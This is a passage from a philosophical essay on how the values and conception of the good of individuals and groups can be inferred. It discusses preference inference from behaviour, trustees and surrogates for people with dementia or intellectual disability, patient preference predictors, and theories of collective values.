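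Defenders of Thaler and Sunstein's general approach have also tried to do without an inner rational agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes two kinds of rationality, one concerned with how a person reasons and the other with how well her attitudes fit together. If we purify Ana's preferences by the second standard, we only have to ask what she would prefer if her attitudes were coherent, and we needn't imagine a perfect reasoner in her head. This answers the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't guarantee a single set of preferences, because Ana could make her attitudes coherent by caring a little less about either the choir or the ward.

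### Telling goals from errors

To call one of Ana's choices a mistake, we need to know what she was aiming at and how well she pursues her aims. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that we can't work out both from her behaviour, even if we know exactly what she would do in every situation. They were writing for AI researchers who wanted programs to infer people's goals by watching them.

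They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, *R*, represents her goals by giving every action in every situation a score from −1 to 1. The planner, *p*, turns those goals into behaviour, *p*(*R*), and contains all her good sense, biases and mistakes. We see only her behaviour, and trying to recover both parts from it is like trying to recover two numbers from their product.

Suppose Ana has two options every Thursday and always takes the shift. At least three accounts of her fit perfectly:

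| Score for the shift | Score for the choir | How she decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She takes the option with the higher score |
| 0 | 1 | She takes the option with the lower score |
| 0 | 0 | She takes the shift whatever the scores are |

On the first account she wants to work, on the second she wants to sing but always chooses wrongly, and on the third she wants neither. Watching her for another year wouldn't help, since all three predict the same behaviour. Any goals are compatible with what she does, because we can always pair them with a planner that ignores them.

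Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations, does not exclude the last two accounts, silly as they are. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and by that measure the silly accounts are among the simplest. Once a program describes everything Ana does, it takes only a few more symbols to add that she would do it whatever she wanted. It is just as easy to turn a sensible account into its opposite. If we reverse all her goals and make her planner aim for the worst outcome, the two changes cancel out and the account predicts the same behavior. So simplicity hardly distinguishes Ana from a woman with exactly the opposite goals who fails at everything.

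Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account is probably more complicated than the silly ones, since it has to specify every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of someone's errors would need many details of this kind. Their proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could contrive a language in which the sensible account was the shortest.

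A helper that guessed someone's goals wrong could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result about regret, which is the difference between how well someone's goals could have been served and how well they were. The result is that whatever the helper does, its regret for some set of goals is at least half the maximum possible.

Yet people judge one another's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that we didn't get these from observation alone. Kauppinen's principle of charity, the presumption that other people care about good things, is an assumption of this kind. It may explain why observers with different morals gave different accounts of the same person's values.

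If we assume Ana is perfectly rational, only the first row of the table fits her choices, but we also rule out any mistakes. Many researchers instead assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning they usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If Ana takes the shift on three Thursdays out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, so she values the shift ln 3, or about 1.1 units, more than the choir. This works if her mistakes are random. If she is too timid to refuse her manager face to face, and he always asks that way, we will overestimate how much she values the shift.

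We can allow for a specific bias if we know which one to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann cite programs that infer both someone's preferences and how short-sighted she is. They also think a promising approach is for a program to start by assuming noisy rationality and then adjust its model of how people plan. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried this, and also tried learning people's biases from tasks in which the goals were already known. The second method is like learning how Ana makes mistakes by watching her play chess, where we know she is trying to win, and assuming that she makes similar mistakes elsewhere.

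Later results show how much we can infer with such assumptions. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that if someone is noisily rational in a particular way, we can recover her rewards, up to a constant, by observing her in sufficiently different environments. This supports changing the pay, the cover and the manager one at a time. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023) found that a small error in our model of the person can make the inferred goals very wrong in the worst case, but that under further plausible assumptions the error in the inferred goals stays in proportion to the error in the model.

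The social worker can make a simpler assumption, that Ana can usually recognise her own mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgments of their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions, so Ana won't always be right. But if she wanted to sing and chose the wrong option every week, we would expect her to complain. Her complaints are behaviour too, so to learn from them we have to assume that people mostly complain about what they don't want.

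## Cases of dementia and intellectual disability

Ana can complain if the social worker misreads her, but some people can't. A man who has never used language can't correct a report on what he values, and a woman with advanced dementia may have forgotten what she used to live for. If either of them has a conception of the good, a person can have one without being able to state, organize or revise it.

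Rawls sets aside people with severe cognitive impairments when he assumes that every citizen has both moral powers to a minimum degree. In *Respecting Human Dignity*, Stark describes the resulting conflict between the liberal belief that we owe these people justice and a social contract that seems to cover only rational agents. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis (2005), in *Justice through Trust*, blame the habit of picturing the contract as a bargain. People who can't bargain can still trust others and earn their trust, and Silvers and Francis think principles of justice could develop from such relationships.

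### A conception of the good with a prosthesis

In *Thinking About the Good* (2009), Silvers and Francis argue that a liberal society should accept unusual ways of forming a conception of the good as well as unusual conceptions. One way is to form it with a trustee, who does part or even all of the reasoning and communicating. A prosthetic leg does some of the work of a missing leg, but the person wearing it is still the one walking. They think a trustee can similarly do some of a person's thinking without replacing her ideas with his own.

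Silvers and Francis don't accept every kind of help. McCarthy and Howard (2023), in *Supported Decision-Making*, report that they defend the athletics rule against sprinting on wheels, because wheels replace running while a prosthetic foot imitates it. A trustee who just found the best available home for someone would be like the wheels. A trustee must also keep his own personality out of the result, so that the person is its "sole inspiration". But he needn't be passive. If she badly wants something impossible, he should look for alternatives she could come to care about.

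Silvers and Francis deny that relying on others in this way makes disabled people exceptional. They write that everyone's conception of the good is "socially scripted and interactively developed". If Ana believes that people should look after their own, she probably learned it from her parents.

### Leo and his trustee

Suppose Leo, who is thirty and has never spoken, lives in a group home. His sister takes him swimming every Tuesday, and he laughs all the way there. A trustee could work out what he cares about in roughly these steps:

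1. Watch Leo in many settings, and write down what he seeks out, refuses and gets upset about before trying to explain any of it.
2. Change one thing at a time. Leo might love the water, his sister or the bus ride. If he is just as cheerful when she takes him to a café, the water probably matters less than she does.
3. Make him choose. If he repeatedly gives up swimming to spend the afternoon with her, she comes first.
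4. Offer him things he has never tried, since his present likes depend on what the staff have thought of.
5. Rearrange his week to suit the account so far, and revise it if he resists.

Researchers use a formal version of the third step, called preference assessment, with people who can't say what they like. *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia* compares the results of such tests with what four people with dementia and their carers said. The results mostly matched what they said. Dorothy named drawing as a favourite. In the tests, a puzzle was among her top choices, though neither she nor her carers had listed puzzles. Luka's carers suggested cards, which he didn't particularly favour.

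These tests show what someone likes. To show that Leo values his sister, the trustee needs evidence from a longer period. For example, Leo might wait at the window on Tuesdays and seem low for days if she doesn't come, even if other people visit.

The trustee might be wrong about what Leo cares about, or about what matters most to him, and further observation could expose either mistake. It is harder to tell when the trustee has attributed to Leo a reason he doesn't have. If the trustee writes that Leo values family or keeping fit, Leo may never do anything that contradicts it. A second observer with different tastes would help, as with the social worker's notes on Ana. It would also help to check whether the trustee writes much the same report about all his clients.

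### Whose conception it is

Kristina Chew, whose son Charlie is autistic and speaks very little, writes about him knowing that she may be very wrong about what he experiences. As McCarthy and Howard explain, she most fears that people who can't decode what he means will replace his voice with their own.

The history of facilitated communication justifies her fear. A facilitator supports a disabled person's hand while the person types. In controlled tests in the early 1990s, researchers showed the two people different pictures. When the typed word named either picture, it was typically the one the facilitator had seen. Many facilitators had sincerely believed that they were only steadying a hand. A trustee may be just as unaware of his own influence, especially since people tend to see in others the values they themselves approve of. Clegg, Murphy and Almack (2017), in *Liberal Individualism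 and Deleuzean Relationality in Intellectual Disability*, studied young people with severe intellectual disabilities and concluded that few of the young people's supposed choices were informed, or were made by someone with the capacity to choose.

Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, object that even a perfectly faithful trustee wouldn't make the conception of the good the person's own. The trustee may fit it to the person and revise it when she shows discomfort, but the trustee is still the one who creates it. Their objection concerns people with the most radical limitations, who aren't self-conscious and can't reason about what to do. Such a person can inspire an account of her good, but she can't assess it or suggest changes. Wasserman and McMahan add that an attentive owner could produce an equally personal account for a pet.

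Everyone depends on others, but that isn't an adequate reply. Ruth didn't write her church's creed, but she understands and affirms it, and she could reject it. Leo may be unable to take any attitude to the sentence "Leo puts his sister first", but it can be true anyway. The trustee has discovered that he loves her and is ready to give up swimming for her. But if Leo has no beliefs about why she matters, the trustee can only invent them. So the prosthesis can express Leo's attachments but can't supply him with convictions.

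The point about pets is harder to dismiss. If one lasting attachment that outweighs other wants is enough for a partial conception of the good, then some dogs probably have a partial conception too. That sounds odd, but avoiding it by denying that anything matters to Leo would be worse.

### Deciding together

In supported decision-making, a person reaches a decision with the help of someone she trusts, instead of having a guardian decide for her. McCarthy and Howard favour this approach but reject the comparison of the helper to a prosthesis. They point out that people often trust a helper because of his personality and his history with them, and may not want him to suppress either. They prefer to compare the helper to an octopus's arm, which explores partly on its own while the brain keeps central control.

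They argue that the trustee must not have the power to commit the patient to a decision that ignores her "evaluative perspective", meaning her stable loves, interests and aversions, whether or not she has reflected on them. He must justify each decision publicly in terms of that perspective. She must have the chance to contest both the decision and his role in it, and it must not be possible to interpret her as contesting either. She must also get regular opportunities to replace him without giving a reason.

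McCarthy and Howard contrast this with a 2007 ruling by an American appeals court in *Doe v. District of Columbia*. The court held that decisions about surgery for people who had never had legal capacity should follow their best interests, because nobody could determine their true wishes. According to McCarthy and Howard, the plaintiffs had expressed clear wishes about the surgery. Even if the court was right that the plaintiffs couldn't weigh the medical risks, they may still have had values that someone else could have considered on their behalf.

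McCarthy and Howard's proposal is weakest where it treats the absence of protest as endorsement. Leo may have learned long ago that protesting doesn't help. McCarthy and Howard want doctors, advocates and social workers to challenge the trustee, but if the disagreement persists, they would normally defer to the trustee's interpretation. He has probably known Leo longest, which also makes it hard for anyone else to spot his mistakes.

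### Margo

Someone with dementia was once able to speak for herself. Wasserman and McMahan accept that a surrogate who follows instructions she left can be carrying out her will. But those instructions may conflict with what she seems to want now.

In 1991, Andrew Firlik described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he had met as a medical student. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and didn't seem to remember people's names. She was also one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin asks what we should do if, before her illness, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease. She might now have pneumonia, for example, which antibiotics would probably cure.

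Dworkin would respect the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, in enjoying things and avoiding pain, from critical interests, which come from a person's convictions about what makes her life good. He thinks Margo can no longer form critical interests but keeps the ones she formed earlier. If she believed that years of dementia would spoil her life, prolonging them makes her life worse by her own standards, however much she enjoys the painting. Dworkin adds that respecting her autonomy means respecting the decision she made when she was able to make one.

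The American legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 in defense of the present patient. Margo is now content, doesn't remember the document and would lose the rest of her life if it were followed. When she signed it, she may have had little idea what dementia would be like for her, and she can't change her mind now. Dresser also doubts that most people care as much about the shape of their lives as a whole as Dworkin supposes, since many live day to day. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes a blunter claim, that it is "nonsense" to say that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many people whose minds are severely impaired.

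Dresser's doubt about the shape of a life is especially relevant to Ana. Suppose Ana develops dementia at seventy without having signed an advance directive. To apply Dworkin's view, her doctors would have to reconstruct her critical interests from an implicit conception of the good, which may never have included any view about how a life should end. The beer drinker's critical and experiential interests might coincide. If he lived for evenings in front of the television, he could still have much of what he lived for after developing dementia.

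### Jaworska on patients who still value

Dworkin and Dresser both treat the present Margo mainly as someone who enjoys and suffers. Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, argues that many patients with Alzheimer's can still value things, and so can still generate critical interests, after losing their grasp of their lives as a whole. One of her examples is Dr B, a patient who took part in research by the psychologist Steven Sabat. Dr B struggled to find words, but he regarded the research as a serious scientific project and was proud to contribute to it.

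According to Jaworska, a person who values something, rather than merely wanting it, thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and her sense of her own worth may depend on living up to it. She doesn't need to remember her youth or plan for next year to do either. She could also have the emotions that Scheffler's conditions require, and find them appropriate, without any view of her life as a whole.

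Such a patient may still need help to act on her values. In another of Jaworska's examples, a man with dementia badly wants a new truck but doesn't realise that buying it would threaten his grandchildren's financial security. If he still values their security, a relative who stops the purchase serves his present values, even though she frustrates his desire for the truck.

Firlik's description doesn't show whether Margo valued her painting or only enjoyed it. If she was upset when somebody smudged the picture, and insisted on fixing it, she probably valued it. If she was just as happy doing something else when the paints ran out, we have no reason to think she did. Jaworska's reply to Dworkin would protect her only in the first case, while Dresser's would protect her in both.

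### Valuing before and after

The cases of Dr B and Leo suggest that people can value things without an ordered view of what makes life worthwhile. In dementia, valuing can outlast such a view. A patient may forget how she used to rank her commitments, and why, but still feel proud, ashamed or anxious about some of them. Leo valued things before he had a more general view, and he may never form one. Most children probably develop in a similar order, since they love particular people long before they have opinions about how to live.

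It is less clear that someone can value things without even a partial conception of the good. Frankfurt pointed out that caring about something has to last for a while. If a patient clings to a doll in the morning, ignores it in the afternoon, and treats everything else she picks up the same way, we should say that she wants things without valuing them. If she looks for the doll every day and won't go to lunch without it, she values it, but she also has a lasting attachment for which she turns down other things, which is all that a partial conception requires. So a patient can still value things after losing the ordering and the outlook, but probably not after losing every part of the conception.

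### What relatives can predict

When a patient can't make her own medical decisions, doctors usually turn to her relatives. Under the standard of "substituted judgment", a relative should choose what the patient would have chosen. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how well relatives and other surrogates predict patients' choices. As *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains, researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as ventilation in imaginary situations, then separately asked the surrogates to predict the answers. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers.

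The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, according to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*. They did better on questions about the patient's current health (79 per cent) than on questions about dementia (58 per cent). If the answers are yes or no, random guessing would be right half the time. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a newer review of scenarios involving cognitive impairment, gives a median accuracy of 71 per cent, with results ranging from 33 to 100 per cent.

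Even a high score may not show that a relative knows the patient well. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a study in which 200 pairs of people considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke:

| | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts yes | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicts no | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right in 192 cases, or 96 per cent. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed yes would have been right in 97.5 per cent. A measure called kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Given how often each group said yes, chance would produce about 95.1 per cent agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining 4.9 points that the surrogates achieved, which is 0.9 divided by 4.9, or about 0.18. Patients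 were more divided about whether they would join a certain kind of clinical trial, and kappa for that question was −0.02.

*I Wish I Knew* reports that discussing a patient's wishes beforehand may not make surrogates much more accurate at predicting them, and seems only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. But in one small study in the review of cognitive impairment, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. Perhaps it helps when someone other than the surrogate asks the questions.

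A surrogate can also predict a patient's treatment choices without knowing her conception of the good. Ana's brother might guess correctly that she would refuse a ventilator but be wrong about why. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* comes closer to testing whether surrogates have this knowledge. It asked them to predict how patients see the story of their lives, and they did poorly at that too. It also cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to her preferences, so some of them may have known what she wanted and decided against it.

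### Predicting a patient from her own writings

Some bioethicists think software could do better. Early proposals for a "patient preference predictor" relied on what similar patients wanted. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin likened such predictions to "naked statistical evidence", which courts are reluctant to convict on. Even if most people of Ana's age would refuse a treatment, that doesn't show that she would. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) sketches a more personal system that would combine other patients' decisions with Ana's answers to extra questions. It warns that the system might misrepresent her, or make decisions she had never considered.

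In 2024, the bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on material by or about the individual patient, such as her e-mails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questions about her values. Doctors or relatives could then use the model to predict what she would want. This largely answers Sharadin's objection, because the evidence would concern Ana herself.

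Researchers have tested easier tasks than the one Earp and colleagues have in mind. Nolan and colleagues (2024) invented 50 incapacitated patients, gave each of them several sets of values and asked language models to recommend treatment. Experts rated how well the recommendations reflected those values, giving them an average of about 3.6 out of 5. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four language models by adding a statement to each case, such as that the patient cares more about quality of life than its length, and comparing each recommendation with the one the model gave when the patient stated no preference. In both studies, researchers gave the model the patient's values. To test the personal predictor, they would have to hide some of a real patient's answers, have the model infer them from her writings, and compare its score with her relatives' and with the score from always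 guessing the most common answer.

Ana's writings may mislead. Her messages are mostly about shifts and bus times, and she may sound braver in them than she feels. Her medical records could mislead even more. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' records matched their stated wishes only 30.2 per cent of the time. A model trained on such records might learn the hospital's usual practices and present them as the patient's wishes.

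Relatives also have reservations. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but they commonly said that surrogates should decide how to use it. Some worried that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care, or that it would be biased against minorities. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than her predicted choice.

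The choice of training material also favours one side of the dispute about Margo, who has dementia. A model trained on what she wrote before her illness could at best predict what she wanted then. A hospital that followed its predictions would be siding with Dworkin, perhaps without noticing, and would learn nothing from them about how she behaves at her easel now. Leo has never written anything, so a model could be trained only on what other people have written about him.

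## Individual and collective conceptions

A colleague who hears that Ruth belongs to a strict church, or that Ana sings in a choir, will probably assume that she cares about what the group stands for. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on what it means for a group to stand for something and how closely the group's view is tied to its members' views.

### Four claims about one choir

Suppose someone says that Ana's choir believes singing is worth doing for its own sake, even if nobody comes to listen. This could mean any of four things:

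1. **Most members believe it.** If 25 of the 40 singers would each say so, the claim is true, even if each of them supposes that she is the only one.
2. **They believe it in common and know that they do.** The singers have talked about it in the pub. Each knows that the others agree, and that they know she agrees.
3. **They are jointly committed to it.** At a general meeting, the singers resolved that this is what the choir is about. A member who later grumbles about the empty pews is going back on something.
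4. **The choir holds it, whatever the members think.** The founders wrote it into the constitution in 1962, and the committee still turns down paid weddings because of it. The founders are dead, and most of the present singers would love an audience.

We can establish the first claim by counting people, and it doesn't follow from either of the last two. The singers might have passed their resolution to please the conductor while privately wanting applause.

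### Sandel's three kinds of community

Sandel distinguishes three kinds of community in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice*. In an instrumental community, people cooperate only to get what each privately wants. A tenor might join the choir because it is cheaper than singing lessons. In a sentimental community, the members share some final ends and regard cooperating as good in itself. Sandel finds this idea in Rawls, who describes musicians each perfecting one instrument so that together they can do what none could do alone. In a constitutive community, belonging is part of who the members are, which they discover rather than choose.

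A constitutive community can shape someone who disagrees with it, so we can't always learn a member's conception of the good from the group's. Suppose Ruth's divorced sister left the church ten years ago. She still knows the hymns by heart, feels uneasy in a shop on a Sunday morning, and argues with the minister in her head. The church made her who she is about as much as it did Ruth, but she rejects most of what it teaches.

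One choir can also be a different kind of community for different singers. It may be instrumental for the tenor, sentimental for Ana, and constitutive for an old bass who has sung there since he was eight. We would have to find out which kind it is for each singer, so we can't use these categories as a shortcut to what each of them values.

### Taylor on irreducibly social goods

Taylor's argument is about the goods themselves. In his essay "Irreducibly Social Goods", he opposes the assumption, common among economists and utilitarians, that everything good about a society must ultimately be good for one individual or another. National defence is consistent with this assumption, even though we provide it collectively. Moore (2013) explains in *Charles Taylor's Langue/Parole and Alasdair MacIntyre's "Networks of Giving and Receiving"* that a household could in theory raise an army to protect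 only itself. We defend ourselves together because that is the practical way to get something each of us could have separately, unlike friendship, which nobody could have alone.

Hoipkemier (2018) describes Taylor's distinction as one between what is good "for us" and what is good for me and for you. Playing music in an ensemble is among the goods that Hoipkemier says need a "we". Ana can practise the alto line of a motet alone, but the harmony needs the other parts. She would still miss something if she sang along to a flawless recording of them, because part of the good of singing with others is that the singers know they are doing it together.

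Taylor thinks a culture can be good in this way too. According to Rothfork's teaching notes on the essay, *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995)*, Taylor regards it as a confusion to treat a musical culture as only a means to the fine performances it produces, although people often defend such a culture by pointing to them. Water can be drawn with a pump or a bucket, but a well-sung alto line requires a tradition of choral singing, because without one there would be no such thing as an alto line.

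### The individualist's reply

Cross (2024), in *Social Aesthetic Goods and Aesthetic Alienation*, discusses Sacred Harp singing, an American tradition in which singers form four groups facing one another around a hollow square and take turns leading, without an audience. An individualist who thinks that aesthetic value consists in pleasure would say that each singer comes because she enjoys it more than singing alone. Cross replies that the singers also value being part of a shared project for its own sake, and that someone who came only for the pleasure would be alienated from the rest.

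He is probably right about many singers, but he is still describing something that each of them values. A better reply for the individualist is to distinguish the good from the valuing of it. Ana can love the choir's sound on her own, even though it takes forty people to make it. Similarly, a marriage needs two people, but one of them may be devoted to it while the other is planning to leave.

On this view, Taylor has shown something about what can appear in a person's conception of the good, but not that anything other than a person can have one. This matters for describing Ana, because if the social worker writes only that she values singing, a reader might think a karaoke machine would make up for losing the choir.

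### Gilbert on joint commitment

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks that groups can have values in a fuller sense. In *Joint Commitment*, she lists valuing among the everyday concepts she expects to analyse in terms of joint commitment. She had worked out the analysis in a 2005 essay, which De Vecchi (2015) quotes at length in *The Plural Subject Approach to Social Ontology and the Sharing Values Issue*. On Gilbert's account, to have a value is to believe that something has a certain value. A group has a value when its members are jointly committed to believing this "as a body", which means roughly that they must together act as much like a single believer as they can.

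Laitinen (2021), in *Entre Nous*, sets out Gilbert's two conditions for a joint commitment. Each person must express her readiness to be committed together with the others, and it must be common knowledge among them that everyone has done so. After that, no one can cancel the commitment alone, just as Ana can't release herself from a promise to someone else. The members also gain the standing to make demands on one another. If Ana tells a local reporter that singing to an empty church is a waste of an evening, the other altos can disagree with her, and they can also object that they all decided this together.

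Gilbert explains well why the altos feel entitled to complain. But a party to a joint commitment needn't personally hold the belief in question. Ana owes it to the others to speak as a member of a choir that sings for singing's sake, and she can do that without being convinced.

De Vecchi objects that Gilbert treats values like any other object of belief. The singers could jointly commit themselves to believing that the hall is draughty, and this would bind them together in just the same way. De Vecchi prefers the approach of the early twentieth-century German philosopher Max Scheler, who thought that some values are easier to share than others because people don't have to divide them up. If forty singers share a cake, each gets a fortieth of it, but each gets the whole motet. Scheler's approach may help explain why some groups last, which Gilbert doesn't try to explain, but it doesn't undermine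 her account of why members may rebuke one another.

A more serious difficulty is that Gilbert's groups judge things good, whereas valuing also seems to require emotional investment. Laitinen discusses an example of Scheler's that might show how a group can have this investment, in which two parents grieve for their dead child. On one interpretation, they share a single grief, although one of them feels physically sick and the other doesn't. Even so, the couple has no mind apart from the two parents' minds, so the example shows at most that a group can have an emotion through its members' feelings.

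Laitinen also doubts that sharing something always involves a commitment. Taylor imagines two strangers travelling through a hot country. Each knows it is hot and knows that the other knows. When one says "Whew, it's hot", he gives the other no information, but they are now attending to the heat together. Gilbert thinks they have thereby committed themselves, as a body, to recognising the heat. Laitinen points out that one of them could openly refuse to commit himself to anything, and they would still be having a conversation. Likewise, the singers can find out in the pub that they agree about music without anyone gaining the right to hold the others to it.

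### Bratman on agreed weights

Bratman explains what a person values partly by her policies about what to count as a justification. He applied a similar idea to groups in his 2004 essay "Shared Valuing and Frameworks for Practical Reasoning". On his account, people share a value when they have a common policy of giving it weight when they deliberate together. Each person intends that the group follow the policy, these intentions fit together, and everyone knows about them.

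Suppose Ana, Bea and Colin make up the choir's committee and have to choose a spring programme. They have agreed to count musical interest twice as heavily as ticket sales. (Bratman doesn't require exact numbers, but they make the example clearer.)

| | Musical interest | Ticket sales | Score on the agreed weights | Score on Colin's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance motets | 8 | 3 | 19 | 14 |
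| Songs from the shows | 5 | 8 | 18 | 21 |

Colin privately counts ticket sales twice as heavily as musical interest, so he would have chosen the songs. He can still apply the agreed weights honestly and vote for the motets. Bratman sees it as an advantage of his account that people who disagree about what is valuable can share a policy like this. But this means we can't infer Colin's values from the programme, or even from the speech he makes in favour of it.

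Closer relationships may be different. *Deciding Together* describes pairs who deliberate together and accept some considerations as reasons for the two of them. Each cares especially about mutuality, which affects what she is ready to accept. A couple choosing where to live would usually be unhappy to learn that one of them had only been applying the formula, so what they agree on is better evidence about each of them.

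### Three members and three propositions

The choir now applies to become a charity and has to declare its purposes. The committee votes on three statements:

| | The choir is for making good music | The choir is for keeping people company | The choir is for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bea | Yes | No | No |
| Colin | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three members is consistent, but the committee has resolved that the choir is for music, that it is for company, and that it isn't for both. The political philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002, they proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When statements are linked in this way, no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it allows members to hold any consistent opinions, treats all members alike, and settles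 every statement by the same rule, using only the votes on that statement.

The committee therefore has to give something up:

- **Settling each statement by its own vote.** The committee could vote on music and company separately and derive the answer about both. The choir would then be for both, although only Ana thinks so. Or it could vote only on the last statement, in which case it would know that the choir isn't for both but not what it is for.
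- **Having an answer to everything.** If a statement, or its denial, needs more than two thirds of the votes to pass, the results can't conflict. In a committee of three this means unanimity, and here the members are unanimous about nothing.
- **Treating members alike.** The conductor could decide. Her views are consistent, so the choir's would be too.
- **Allowing any consistent opinions.** If the members talked first and Colin came round to Ana's view, majority voting would give a consistent result. But nobody can guarantee that talking will have this effect.

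A group's view can differ even more from its members' views. Suppose that supporting the parish is a third possible purpose, and that each of the three committee members rejects a different purpose and accepts the other two. Every purpose passes by two votes to one. If the committee derives its position from these votes, it holds that the choir exists for all three purposes, which no member believes.

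In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group that keeps its commitments consistent over time can form judgments we couldn't work out from its members' judgments on the same question. This is the best argument that a choir can hold a conception of the good whatever its members think. The choir's position still depends entirely on the votes and the procedure. (Anyone who combines many people's judgments into one set faces the same choices, including developers who do it for an AI system.) But the charity's declaration doesn't show that Ana, Bea or Colin thinks the choir has all three purposes.

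### Variation between and within countries

Psychologists have measured the values of people in many countries, so we can test how much a person's nationality reveals about their values. Schwartz (2011), in *Studying Values*, recalls that he first developed a theory of the values on which individuals differ, the basis of his survey, and then had an unexpected chance to develop one for societies. The second theory has its own scales: embeddedness, hierarchy, mastery, affective autonomy, intellectual autonomy, egalitarianism and harmony.

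He needed separate scales because values that conflict in individuals may go together in countries. Imagine two countries with two people in each:

| | Importance of authority | Importance of humility |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, first person | 2 | 4 |
| Country A, second person | 4 | 2 |
| Country A, average | 3 | 3 |
| Country B, first person | 4 | 6 |
| Country B, second person | 6 | 4 |
| Country B, average | 5 | 5 |

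Suppose that within each of two countries, A and B, people who care more about authority care less about humility, but Country B has the higher average for both. Schwartz's hierarchy scale combines authority with humility, perhaps because people in societies with clear ranks learn both to command and to defer. But a country's high score doesn't show that a typical citizen is especially attached to both.

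The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede had earlier identified four dimensions on which countries differ, but did not find matching dimensions among individuals. In *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different*, Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues used Schwartz's survey to examine how similar the value structures of individuals and countries are. Even a perfect match would show only that the same values go together at both levels, not that people in one country agree with each other.

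Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, addressed that question with three sets of data. One came from nearly 42,000 students and teachers in 67 countries who completed Schwartz's survey. The other two came from representative samples of about 42,000 people in 19 European countries and 85,000 people in 62 countries, and each used a different questionnaire. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and concluded that strong claims that culture determines people's values are false.

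They also ruled out two ways the questionnaires might have hidden larger differences. People might have compared themselves with their neighbours, so that a fairly traditional woman in a very traditional country would rate herself as untraditional. Or people in some countries might have been more inclined than others to give high ratings on any scale.

In research of this kind, nationality typically accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how people rate a value, often less, and differences between people in the same country account for most of the rest. Suppose the share is exactly a tenth, scores are normally distributed, and we compare a country one standard deviation above the average for countries with another one standard deviation below. A random person from the higher-scoring country would score higher than a random person from the other about 68 per cent of the time. So even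 with two countries this far apart, if we used nationality to guess which person scored higher, we would be wrong nearly one time in three.

Agreement within a country can also mislead us, because it may have little to do with national culture. Fischer and Schwartz found that people nearly everywhere attach high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence. We would probably be right to guess that a Norwegian cares about her friends, but her being Norwegian has little to do with it. Only conformity values showed a pattern that suggested a shared national culture.

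In a 2014 article, Schwartz went further and argued that if compatriots agree so little, we should think of a society's culture as a system of values outside people's minds. This system underlies institutions such as schools, courts and markets, and puts pressure on people from outside. A culture in this sense resembles the choir's 1962 constitution, because people have to deal with it whether or not they agree with it.

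It is harder to infer a member's values from the group's when the group is a country, because most people belong to one by birth. People join choirs because they like singing, so we should expect singers and non-singers to differ much more in how they feel about music than Norwegians and Greeks differ in how they feel about authority.

### From a group to one of its members

If all we know about Ana is that she is one of 40 singers, and that 25 of them think singing is worth doing without an audience, we should be about 63 per cent confident that she thinks so too. A single conversation with her should outweigh that estimate. If we know that the singers are jointly committed to the idea, we know what the others may demand of her. We learn even less about her from the constitution, especially if she has never read it.

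How someone came to belong to a group, and what keeps her there, can be much better evidence of her conception of the good than membership alone. A woman who enters a convent at thirty usually spends several years there before she takes her final vows, partly to find out whether she means it. If she takes them when she could have left, we have good reason to think that she shares the order's conception of the good. Ruth was born into her church and would lose most of her family if she left, so her membership shows little about her faith, which we know about because she prays not to lose it.

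How central a belief is to the group also matters. We can be fairly sure that the new nun believes in God, but not that she agrees with the order's views on private property, which she may have gone along with only because they came with the rest.

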